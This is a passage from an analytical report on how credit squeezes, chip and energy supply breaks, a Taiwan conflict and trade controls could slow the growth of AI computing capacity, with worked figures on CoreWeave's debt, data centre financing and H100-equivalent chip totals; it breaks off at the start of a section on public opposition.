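A market shock usually starts when investors lower their expectations. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November about the risks of AI financing, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) noted that analysts expected earnings per share at the technology companies in the S&P 500 to grow about 45 percent a year for three to five years (Lagarde, 2026). An investor who cut that forecast to 35 percent, which would still be very fast growth, would expect profits about a fifth lower after three years and 30 percent lower after five. Lagarde thought a cheaper open-source model or a shortage of energy, chips or grid connections could lead investors to lower their forecasts.

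Lower share prices worry lenders because shareholders absorb losses first, and a company with a lower market value has less room to raise new money by selling shares. Lenders therefore ask for higher yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at today's price, counting both the interest and any gain when the borrower repays in full. When an existing bond's price falls, its yield rises, but the borrower still pays the interest it first agreed, so higher yields cost it money only when it sells new debt.

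Many AI builders will have to refinance fairly soon. In MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026), David Royal of the financial company Thrivent says that many of them have relatively short-term debt, but "you can't refinance it at 15%". An owner who can't replace an old loan has to repay it with cash, sell assets, or negotiate with the lenders. The existing data centre may keep running, but cash used to repay the old loan can't fund the next site.

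Builders can try to sell shares instead, unless the falling market has made that impossible too. If lenders will fund 75 percent of a project, every $1 from shareholders lets a builder borrow another $3, so postponing a $1 billion listing can delay $4 billion of construction.

A large customer can start the same process without missing a payment. Schmedders points out that if a technology giant trimmed its spending plans, investors might mark down shares, bonds and private loans that had looked unrelated. Pimco, for example, put about $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026, on top of its larger holding in Meta's Hyperion project. Investors who lose money on several holdings at once become less willing to lend to other developers, even those with different customers.

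The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 describes much the same sequence, according to now Finance's *聯儲局調查* (2026). Unexpectedly weak earnings could lead to a market fall, tighter credit and less investment, which would then slow the economy. Hedge funds that have borrowed heavily could make the fall worse, because they may have to sell when prices drop. One such fund, Situational Awareness, nearly collapsed in July 2026. Its assets shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion after leveraged bets on AI went wrong, according to Colliander's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (2026).

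### Energy prices and interest rates

Loans can also become more expensive even if nobody changes their mind about AI. The rate a company pays is the yield on government bonds plus a spread, the extra return lenders want for taking the company's risk. In mid-October, the average US junk bond (one rated below investment grade) yielded about 8.13 percent, according to MarketWatch. The spread was only 3.16 percentage points of that, and government yields made up the rest, about three-fifths of the total.

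The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) traces the rise in those yields to disrupted energy supplies. Energy prices rose and pushed up inflation, and the major central banks tightened policy in response. Long-term yields rose with inflation and growing concern about government debt. The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate in September for the first time since 2023, and on 14 October the ten-year US Treasury yielded about 5.19 percent.

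This can affect even hyperscalers with excellent credit. By the end of September, US investment-grade bonds had lost about 3 percent for the year. Morgan Stanley thought this might be enough to make investors pull large sums out of bond funds, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. The bank considered interest rates and the wider economy a bigger test for the rest of the year than the amount of AI debt.

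The ECB also warned that some of the protection against the energy shock was temporary. Governments had been drawing down finite oil reserves, and optimism about AI had been supporting growth and markets. A worse energy shortage could therefore raise borrowing costs and weaken that optimism at the same time, and both would hurt data centre builders.

### The squeeze of 2026

AI companies and their suppliers borrowed heavily in the first half of 2026. By Morgan Stanley's count, global AI-related debt issuance peaked at $113 billion in June. It then fell month by month to about $23 billion in September, when companies sold no AI-related investment-grade bonds in the US market.

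The market stayed open in September, and the 80 percent fall looks steep partly because June was an unusual month. Issuance over the first nine months totalled $466 billion, or about $52 billion a month, so September was 56 percent below average. It was still above the 2025 monthly average of $18 billion. During September, Amazon sold £4.25 billion of sterling bonds, the Japanese investor SoftBank sold about $10 billion of junk bonds, and the data centre operator Crusoe took out a loan of about $500 million.

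Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause rather than a retreat and gave three reasons: companies had done much of the year's borrowing early, new data centres were running into trouble over permits, power and politics, and the jump in interest rates had forced developers and lenders to renegotiate terms on individual projects. The bank earns fees from arranging debt sales, so it has some reason to favour the reassuring reading, but the September deals are more consistent with its account than with a general refusal to lend.

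Weaker borrowers fared worse. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI債務市場急凍* that in September traders quoted a loan of about $18 billion for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Banks including Santander and Jefferies were struggling to sell the loan on to other investors as they had planned. Investors disliked the construction delays, the uncertain power supply and Oracle's growing debts.

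Banks are the first to bear the loss from a discount like this. If they sold the whole loan at those prices, they would lose between $1.6 billion and $2 billion, so they have a reason to keep it. But a bank holding an old loan has less room to make a new one, and it will probably charge the next developer more in case that loan also has to be sold at a discount.

The strain reached neoclouds in October. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent on 14 October. They fell more than 25 percent over five trading days, according to a Reuters figure cited in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). Around the same time, the *Financial Times* reported that SB Energy, a SoftBank-controlled developer, had put its stock market listing on hold. Share prices kept falling, and by mid-November the companies supplying the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of market value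 since June, by Schmedders' count.

### CoreWeave's leases and debts

CoreWeave's business depends on renting out computing capacity for more than its buildings, chips and debts cost. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that CoreWeave signs data centre leases of 15 years or more, while customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sign up for shorter periods. If each customer contract lasted five years, CoreWeave would have to fill the same space again twice before a 15-year lease ended. Each time, it would have to rent at the market price, probably with chips that were no longer the newest.

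Some investors compare CoreWeave to WeWork, which took long leases on offices and rented out desks by the month. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, and its customers do commit to large contracts, so unlike WeWork it doesn't have to refill its space every few weeks. CoreWeave told MarketWatch that these contracts "more than" support its debts. That may be true while the contracts last, but CoreWeave could struggle to keep paying its rent and loans after they expire, especially if many customers leave in the same year.

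CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). (The *New York Times* figure of $72 billion covers all its liabilities, not just borrowing.) If the interest rate on the whole $35.6 billion rose by one percentage point, CoreWeave would pay an extra $356 million a year. It would pay the higher rate immediately on any floating-rate loans, and on the rest only as it refinanced old debts.

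In April, CoreWeave was able to enlarge a bond sale to $2.75 billion at an interest rate of 9.75 percent. On 14 October those unsecured bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar, yielding more than 15 percent. The annual price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose from 5.47 percent of the insured debt at the end of June to about 8.81 percent. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market moves irrational. The shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company, but the bonds recovered less. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 6 November that another CoreWeave bond, due in 2032, was yielding more than 16 percent.

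### What 15 percent would do to a campus

The table below shows how much such a rate would matter for the 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced at $8.2 billion. It assumes that a neocloud borrows 75 percent of the cost, or $6.15 billion, and pays only interest at first. The middle row uses 8.41 percent, the average yield on US junk bonds in mid-October according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

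| Interest rate | Yearly interest on $6.15 billion | Debt that $430 million a year could support | Owner's money then needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | $430 million | $6.15 billion | $2.05 billion |
| 8.41% | $517 million | $5.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 15% | $920 million | $2.9 billion | $5.3 billion |

At 15 percent interest, the neocloud needs another $490 million a year or has to put in more than two and a half times as much of its own money. Few neoclouds could put in that much after their share price fell. To raise the extra $490 million, it would have to charge customers more. Replacing worn-out equipment costs about $1.1 billion a year in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, so interest and replacement together would rise from about $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion. The customer's bill might rise by a third, or by less once power and staff costs are included. A lab desperate for compute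 might pay that, but it would get less compute for the same money.

Delay also costs more at higher interest rates. Once the neocloud has drawn the whole loan, each month without a paying customer costs $36 million in interest at 7 percent and $77 million at 15 percent. A small company that could absorb a late grid connection at 7 percent could run out of cash at 15 percent.

The added interest is much smaller when a hyperscaler buys the chips and a developer borrows only for the building and power supply. The developer's debt is then about $2 billion, and a rise in its interest rate from 7 to 15 percent adds roughly $156 million a year, which Meta or Microsoft could easily cover.

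CoreWeave's 15 percent was the return available to someone buying an existing, unsecured bond from a nervous seller, not the rate on a new data centre loan. CoreWeave still paid 9.75 percent interest on that bond, or about $268 million a year on the whole issue. If the company fails, secured lenders can take the chips or contract payments that back their loans, ahead of unsecured bondholders. A new secured loan should therefore carry a lower rate, and lower still if a customer such as Microsoft has promised to pay for the capacity. Morgan Stanley found that spreads on secured data centre bonds moved mainly with construction risk, such as late permits or uncertain leases, and that operating data centres were less affected.

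The traded yield still matters for the part of a project that secured lenders won't fund. If the neocloud raised the last quarter of its $8.2 billion with unsecured bonds at 15 percent, it would pay about $308 million a year in interest on them. The other three quarters, borrowed as secured debt at 8.41 percent, would cost only about $517 million a year. A builder without spare cash may be unable to build at all if it can't afford to borrow the last quarter.

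### Which projects stopped

The *Financial Times* reported that developers or authorities had delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large US data centre projects in 2026. The count comes from RegLayer, a firm that collects regulatory data, and it combines three quite different outcomes. Local opposition and missing power account for some of the trouble, so the 47 can't serve as a measure of what the credit squeeze did. Individual cases are more informative:

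| Project or builder | Position in autumn 2026 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nscale, Loughton, England | Microsoft reportedly withdrew as main customer; the grid is not expected to supply power until the 2030s | Delayed, perhaps cancelled |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Construction running late; loan trading below face value | Delayed and dearer |
| SB Energy | Listing on hold; no data centre yet complete | Funding delayed |
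| Nebius, 5 gigawatts planned | About a fifth of the money raised | Mostly unfunded |
| CoreWeave, 51 data centres | Existing sites operating; unsecured bonds at distressed prices | Future borrowing dearer |

None of these reports describes a project that ended because lenders refused to finance it. The obstacle at Loughton, the most serious case, was electricity. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged and that it is considering other power sources and sites. In New Mexico, construction delays helped cause the financing trouble, the reverse of what is usually expected in a market shock. Refusals are hard to count because a developer who never finds a lender may never announce a project.

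SB Energy has the largest gap between its plans and its funding. It needs $174 billion to deliver on contracts that should bring in $430 billion, mostly from OpenAI. If shareholders had to provide a quarter of the $174 billion, they would put in about $43.5 billion, almost as much as the $50 billion valuation SB Energy was seeking. Even a successful listing could therefore have raised only part of the money. The rest depends on whether lenders trust OpenAI to pay despite its losses.

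Nscale is also vulnerable to delays. In August it had about 25,000 advanced chips running, around 5 percent of the number it plans. Microsoft and Anthropic account for some 85 percent of its contracts, and Anthropic can abandon a $45 billion deal if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. If financing were delayed by a few months, Nscale could therefore lose the customer whose payments were supposed to repay the loan.

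The investment firm Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35 percent of the US data centre pipeline was credible. Many projects in the other 65 percent might never have opened even in a calm market, since developers often announce sites before they have power, customers or money. Losing such projects in a market shock would therefore remove little compute that labs could have counted on.

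OpenAI was the frontier lab most exposed to the trouble. It is SB Energy's main customer, and Oracle's New Mexico site is part of Stargate, the programme to build data centres for OpenAI. Anthropic faced some of the same risk through Nscale. Google DeepMind uses Alphabet's own data centres, so it could largely ignore the price of neocloud bonds.

### Borrowing resumes

The squeeze did not stop companies from borrowing for long. Ehsan's *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (2026) reported on 27 October that corporate bond sales had passed their pandemic-era record. By then Pimco had halved both its Oracle and Meta holdings, and Schmedders writes that "gargantuan new debt issuance" later drove prices down. Borrowers could evidently sell very large amounts of debt around the start of November, though existing bondholders lost money as they did so.

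Spending by the largest companies hardly paused. In the third quarter, the four biggest hyperscalers' capital expenditure was 84 percent higher than a year earlier, even though September was the second-weakest month of the year so far for AI debt. Morgan Stanley expected six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to spend about $1.4 trillion in 2027, while most analysts expected $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The bank described the stronger hyperscalers as largely insensitive to high rates. They held $1.32 of cash for every $1 of debt and expected to earn more on their investments than they paid in interest.

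Lagarde wrote that hyperscalers' bond sales had raised their own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. Colliander added that lenders had begun to charge them more than they charged other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. The ECB thinks this may mean that investors consider the ratings too generous. But it had found only small and temporary effects on other companies' bond sales.

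Companies with large profits could thus raise money again while CoreWeave's bonds stayed in distress. If that pattern holds in a deeper crash, construction would first shift from neoclouds and specialist developers to hyperscalers. Total compute would fall only if the hyperscalers chose not to fill the gap or also lost access to cheap debt. The 2026 squeeze was not severe enough to test either possibility.

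### Warnings from central banks

Central banks are mainly concerned with the damage AI debt could do to the financial system, but their work also helps show how far a shock could reach. Colliander reports that the ECB's November review compares the rapid move to debt with the dotcom bubble and with US mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis, but does not call AI a bubble. In 2026, most hyperscalers' capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow. Much of their debt will outlast the chips it pays for, so they may have to buy new chips while still repaying the debt on the old ones.

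The ECB is also concerned about new share listings. Its staff expect US listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025, and waves of listings have often come near the top of the market. If this one has too, Anthropic raised money in November at an unusually good time, and OpenAI, which is waiting until 2027, may face worse conditions.

The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt issuance for advanced computing by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. That made up about 31 percent of bond sales by investment-grade companies outside finance, compared with less than 6 percent in 2023, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. Lenders who wanted to keep buying corporate bonds would probably struggle to avoid such a large group of borrowers or find others to replace them. The Fed's $680 billion and Morgan Stanley's $466 billion cover different periods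 and kinds of debt, so the difference doesn't show a surge in October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed includes some privately sold securities and leaves out others.

Estimates of the companies' total obligations also differ less than they seem to. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies, obligations that have grown faster than the companies' debt. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports more than $800 billion of ordinary debt at seven technology firms. Together these come to about $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's total of just over $4 trillion. The ECB's estimate is higher, at more than $4 trillion before ordinary debt. These totals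 are mostly future payments counted at full value, and many of the payments buy something useful, so the totals overstate what the companies would lose in a crash.

The Fed sees two possible effects of the guarantees in a downturn. Large companies could absorb losses that would otherwise bankrupt small developers, which would protect construction already under way. But the large companies might then have to pay much more than their balance sheets show, and cut their next projects to afford it.

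Banks could probably survive a correction. The Fed puts the exposure of the largest US bank groups at close to $1 trillion, but that figure covers big technology firms and power utilities as well as data centre developers. Lagarde considers the euro area's exposure to AI debt low for now and expects falling share prices to do it more harm. Investment funds are a greater weakness than banks. US technology and AI companies make up 16 to 26 percent of the shares held by euro area non-bank investors, depending on the type of investor, and funds that face withdrawals may have to sell whatever they can.

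Realtid, Colliander's outlet, reports that the International Monetary Fund has also warned that a leveraged AI boom threatens world markets. The Bank of England says weaker borrowers face higher refinancing costs. It is running a scenario exercise on private markets, with a full report due in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, Hepp's test is one of the few that estimate the effects of an AI correction, and the credit losses it found are small compared with a year of hyperscaler spending.

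### Indicators to watch

The price of default insurance is a less exact indicator than it seems. Under the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a price of 8.81 percent a year implies about a 52 percent chance that CoreWeave will default within five years. But sellers of insurance also want payment for taking the risk, so the true chance is probably lower. Even if a company defaults, its data centres can keep running.

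| Indicator | What a bad reading suggests | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly AI debt sales | Lenders are withdrawing | Companies borrow in bursts; September 2026 looked terrible beside June and normal beside 2025 |
| Yield on one traded bond | That borrower will struggle to refinance | It reflects an existing, often unsecured debt, and says little about hyperscalers |
| Average junk bond spread | Lenders are avoiding risk generally | It was only 3.16 points in October, when the weakest group of borrowers paid 12.67 |
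| Price of a loan that banks are trying to sell | Banks will be slower to fund the next project | The builder may already have its money |
| Postponed listings | Developers will run short of shareholders' money | Companies also wait for a better price; Anthropic raised a record sum while others waited |
| AI share prices | Investors expect lower profits | Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in a day and it kept its spending plans |
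| Hyperscaler spending plans | Less compute will arrive in a year or two | Microsoft cut its 2026 plan because suppliers were late, and dearer chips can raise spending without adding compute |
| Cancelled projects | Planned compute has disappeared | Many announced sites never had power, customers or funding |

Hyperscaler spending plans deserve the most weight in estimating the effect on AI, because hyperscalers buy most of the chips. Bond prices give earlier warning but raise many false alarms. A fall in bond prices is much more worrying if hyperscalers then lower their spending plans for the following year and blame financing costs or weak demand.

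## Follow a break in chip, energy or materials supply

If a chip factory stops working, a hyperscaler can receive fewer chips even after raising its planned spending. A financial shock leaves the factories, engineers and half-built data centres in place, so work can restart once somebody agrees to pay. After a physical break, extra money mostly affects who gets the remaining supply, because a new chip factory takes years to build at any price. Installed chips keep running after both kinds of shock, so the damage to AI progress depends on how far the supply of new compute falls and for how long.

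### Chips in use, added and retired

The basic account has one line:

*compute at the end of a year = compute at the start + new chips − retired chips*

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, so customers must have bought about 13 million during 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the recent trend, customers bought about 33 million more, bringing the total to about 53 million. That would be 2.7 times the total at the end of 2025, close to the 2.6-fold yearly growth in capacity that Epoch AI's *AI chips* gave in November 2026.

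Retiring old chips barely reduces the total while it grows this fast. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. In its quarterly data, the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the 53 million total. Even if every chip sold before 2025 failed at once, the total would fall by about 13 percent.

Chips also take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. With a three-month delay, roughly 11 million would be waiting for installation at the end of 2026. If every factory stopped on 1 January 2027, the compute in use would still rise by about a quarter over the next few months as these were installed.

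### The narrow points

The replacement times below are rough, and rest on how long comparable projects have taken.

| Supply | Who provides it | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML alone | A decade or more for a rival to catch up |
| Advanced chip making | TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan | 3 to 5 years for a new factory |
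| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 2 to 3 years for a new plant |
| Chip packaging | Mostly TSMC | 1 to 2 years for new lines |
| Power equipment | Many makers of transformers, few of large gas turbines | 2 to 5 years' wait for large items |
| Helium | About a third from the Gulf and a third from the US | Months to redirect shipments, years to add production |

ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chip makers began using the technology in volume only around 2019. If ASML stopped delivering machines, its customers could keep using the ones they have for as long as they could get parts and repairs, but they couldn't expand. Even so, this might not affect AI at first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025.

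A break in Taiwan would do far more harm. TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Voronoi's *Ranked* counts roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Only 132,000 came from Huawei, which uses a separate Chinese supply chain, so about 97 percent of the new compute came from companies that rely on TSMC. Taiwan's share of all advanced chip making is lower. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), while ITIF (2025), a US think tank, gives 92 percent, probably because it uses older data and a narrower definition. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but the first Arizona plant took more than four years from announcement to volume production.

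High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor quickly and is the most expensive part of an AI chip. It was already scarce in December 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their memory in South Korea, so a war in East Asia could cut off memory and processors together.

TSMC then joins the memory and the processor into one package. A data centre can't use a processor made in Arizona until it is packaged, so a new factory outside Taiwan protects AI progress only if it has packaging lines nearby.

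A shortage of transformers or turbines would have a different effect, because factories would keep producing chips but there wouldn't be enough power to run them. Companies could install those chips later, or send them to sites that already had power. A shortage of helium, which chip makers use to cool silicon wafers, would be even easier to handle. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that chip making uses 24 percent of the world's helium supply. If a third of that supply vanished, the rest would still be nearly three times what chip makers need, and they could outbid most other buyers.

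AI companies can get through a shortage by outbidding other buyers when those buyers use most of the scarce material. This doesn't work for high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, because AI chips already take most of the supply.

### What the 2026 war in the Middle East did

The war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, is a test case for the easier kind of shortage. It stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and disrupted about 20 percent of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. By early April, gas prices had risen about 70 percent in Europe and Asia. US prices had stayed flat because American export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid more gas away from American users.

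High power prices alone would not stop chip production in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, though their factories looked vulnerable because 30 to 40 percent of the electricity there comes from gas. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of its revenue. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000 to make it. If electricity accounts for 3 percent of that $10,000, a tenfold rise in power prices would add $2,700 to the cost of a chip that earns Nvidia a gross profit of $30,000. A government might still have to ration power, though Taiwan and South Korea would probably protect their chip factories ahead of other industries.

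Data centres already running also had some protection against higher energy prices. Each year, an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity at US prices and rents for more than $15,000. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia had less protection because their owners could still cancel them. Epoch AI thought that an energy shortage that raised total costs by 10 to 20 percent could end some projects there, and that some of them might eventually move to the US.

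Iran sent drones against Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, interrupting Amazon's service, according to Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*. Iran also struck an Oracle site. None of these sites was an AI data centre, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that is planned to start at more than one gigawatt and eventually reach five. Epoch AI expected fear of future attacks to deter more builders than the damage itself, but doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres.

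The threat to Gulf investment was mostly a forecast. Oil and gas pay for the region's sovereign wealth funds, which hold more than $5 trillion, and a long closure would leave them with less to invest. As of 12 March, Saudi Arabia and the UAE said they had no plans to change their investment strategies. Epoch AI estimated Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year. Even $50 billion would be about 7 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. A lab that depended on outside money had more to lose than those companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in a leaked memo that the Middle East could easily supply $100 billion or more, but Anthropic's record share sale in November showed that it had other sources of money.

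Many of the spring's warnings went further than these effects:

- Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) said the war threatened to squeeze the industrial materials that chip makers depend on.
- The Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026) pointed to helium and bromine, another material used in chip making.
- The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) considered hyperscalers at risk because gas supplies about 40 percent of US data centres' power.

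The Star's warning depended on higher gas prices reaching the US, and in the first weeks they did not. The warnings about materials have not come true on a scale visible in chip sales. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. In October, Epoch AI saw signs that growth in total sales was slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The war seems to have cost AI builders more through higher interest rates than through materials shortages. It was a poor test of what would happen if AI builders lost access to a product that only one company can make.

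### A blockade or war over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics modelled that harder case. It thinks a full blockade or an invasion is unlikely for now, but expects the risk to rise.

| First-year effect | Chinese blockade | War between the US and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of advanced electronics | down 60% | down 75% outside China |
| World GDP | down 5.3% | down 9.6% |
| US GDP | down 3.2% | down 6.6% |
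| China's GDP | down 8.9% | down 11% |
| South Korea's GDP | not given | down 23% |
| Taiwan's GDP | down 12.5% | down 40% (assumed) |

Both scenarios last a year, mainly to make them comparable. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is plausible and that a blockade would end much sooner than a year. Chip inventories would run out within weeks. If a blockade left the factories intact but idle for lack of materials, restarting exports could take months. In a war, bombing could damage the factories, and cyberattacks or cut cables could disable them. Bloomberg Economics doesn't estimate how long rebuilding would take, but the Arizona plant suggests several years, even with TSMC's experienced engineers and a working supply chain.

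Earlier estimates vary widely. A 2022 industry report, which Finviz cites via *The New York Times*, estimated that a blockade could reduce US output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent. ITIF cites a 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission in which a major disruption raises US prices for logic chips by 59 percent. That figure is an average across chips for cars, phones and many other products, including some chips that other countries can make. It is little help in estimating the effect on AI chips, which might be unavailable at almost any price.

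The 60 percent fall in Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario is also too small for AI, because it reflects Taiwan's share of all advanced chip making, and AI depends on Taiwan more heavily than that share suggests. The next table starts from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and shows how different losses would change that number by the end of 2027.

| New chips in 2027 | H100-equivalents added | Total at the end of 2027 | Below trend |
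| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales grow 2.5-fold again | 83 million | 137 million | – |
| Sales stay at the 2026 level | 33 million | 87 million | 37% |
| Sales fall 62% from the 2026 level | 13 million | 66 million | 52% |
| No new chips | 0 | 53 million | 61% |
| No new chips, and all those sold before 2025 fail | 0 | 47 million | 66% |

A complete one-year stop would leave the world with about as much compute as it had when the stop began, but only about 39 percent of what it would otherwise have had, because the missing year would have added more chips than all earlier years combined. At this rate of growth, total compute depends far more on the supply of new chips than on how quickly old ones wear out.

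The length of the setback then depends on how production restarts. If factories made 83 million H100-equivalents in 2028, the number they would otherwise have made in 2027, total compute would run exactly one year late. If they made only 33 million, as in 2026, total compute would reach 87 million at the end of 2028, about a year and a half late. Each further year of rebuilding would add roughly another year. Chips sold in 2025 and 2026, which make up most of the total, would also start to wear out before a destroyed factory could be replaced. Labs would probably keep them in service longer than usual. Epoch AI found that developers publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, but they normally switch because a better chip is for sale.

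A frontier lab could still gain computing power if the world's total stopped growing, by taking over chips from other users. In Epoch AI's median estimates, the five best-supplied developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 percent of all those running, assuming chips took three months to install. Taking every other user's chips could have increased their supply about 2.6-fold, roughly one ordinary year's growth. In practice they would get less, because Google and Meta need many of their chips for search, advertising and cloud customers.

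A war over Taiwan would probably narrow the American lead over China in AI compute only slightly, even though China's AI chip production depends less on Taiwan. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that everyone would lose TSMC's output and that Chinese factories would be harder to cut off. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and 10 percent to China. Applied to 53 million H100-equivalents, those shares give the US about 38 million and China about 5 million. If the US received nothing for a year while Huawei kept up its 2026 output of less than a million, the American lead would shrink from about seven times to about six. China's wider economy would also suffer badly, since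 Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American economy.

### Trade controls as a chosen disruption

Governments can also cut off supply deliberately, and the US has done this to China long enough for some of the results to be visible. It has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and loosened them later that year. US allies help restrict the machines and memory that China would need to make its own advanced AI chips.

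Chinese developers' compute kept growing under these controls, but more slowly than their rivals'. *The New York Times* estimated that Chinese companies together had 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to the newsletter post *Weekly*. Over the same two years, OpenAI went from about 103,000, less than half the Chinese total, to 1.74 million, about 50% more than the Chinese total.

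Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Chinese officials have sometimes added restrictions of their own. After Washington moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese customs at first blocked the chips, according to TIME.

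Controls on equipment and memory may matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips, because they stop China from making the chips it can't buy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute after the H20 restrictions, but IFP, a US think tank, argues that the equipment controls keep Huawei from producing at scale. If Huawei can't get foreign memory, Epoch AI expects the company's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Someone judging a new trade restriction should therefore check whether it also blocks the equipment needed to make substitutes.

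China's own controls have so far put less pressure on frontier labs. In October 2026 China drafted export controls on AI technology, but American labs buy their chips elsewhere and build their own models, so such controls would have little or no effect on their compute.

Critical minerals give China more leverage. *An Evolving AI Supply Chain* (Mulani, 2025) describes China's dominance of the production and processing of minerals used in chips, data centres and power equipment. China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, in 2023. It banned their sale to the US in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. World sales of AI chips kept growing about 2.5-fold a year throughout, so any effect on AI was too small to see. A complete ban in wartime could do much more damage. Bloomberg Economics expects China to impose one immediately,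 but its estimates leave out the effects.

The US chip controls give the best evidence of how far a restricted developer falls behind. China has a seventh of America's compute, which at the recent rate of growth puts it a little over two years behind in compute. Its best models were only some months behind in late 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) described Chinese models as catching up on benchmarks despite the American lead in chips. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security nevertheless told TIME that access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress".

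Both can be true, because a developer with few chips can still learn from those with many. Chinese labs can study published methods, test rival models and skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would hold back the leaders as well, and they would have nobody ahead of them to copy. An equally large shortage of compute would therefore probably set the whole field back by more than China's lag of some months.

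## Follow public opposition and political change

A hyperscaler with money and chips still needs places to build data centres, and in the US most of the permissions come from state and local officials. A developer refused by one county can often wait or build elsewhere, but if a large state stops issuing permits, many projects are delayed at once and frontier labs may receive noticeably less compute.

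### Who can refuse

| What a developer needs | Who can refuse it | How long a refusal lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
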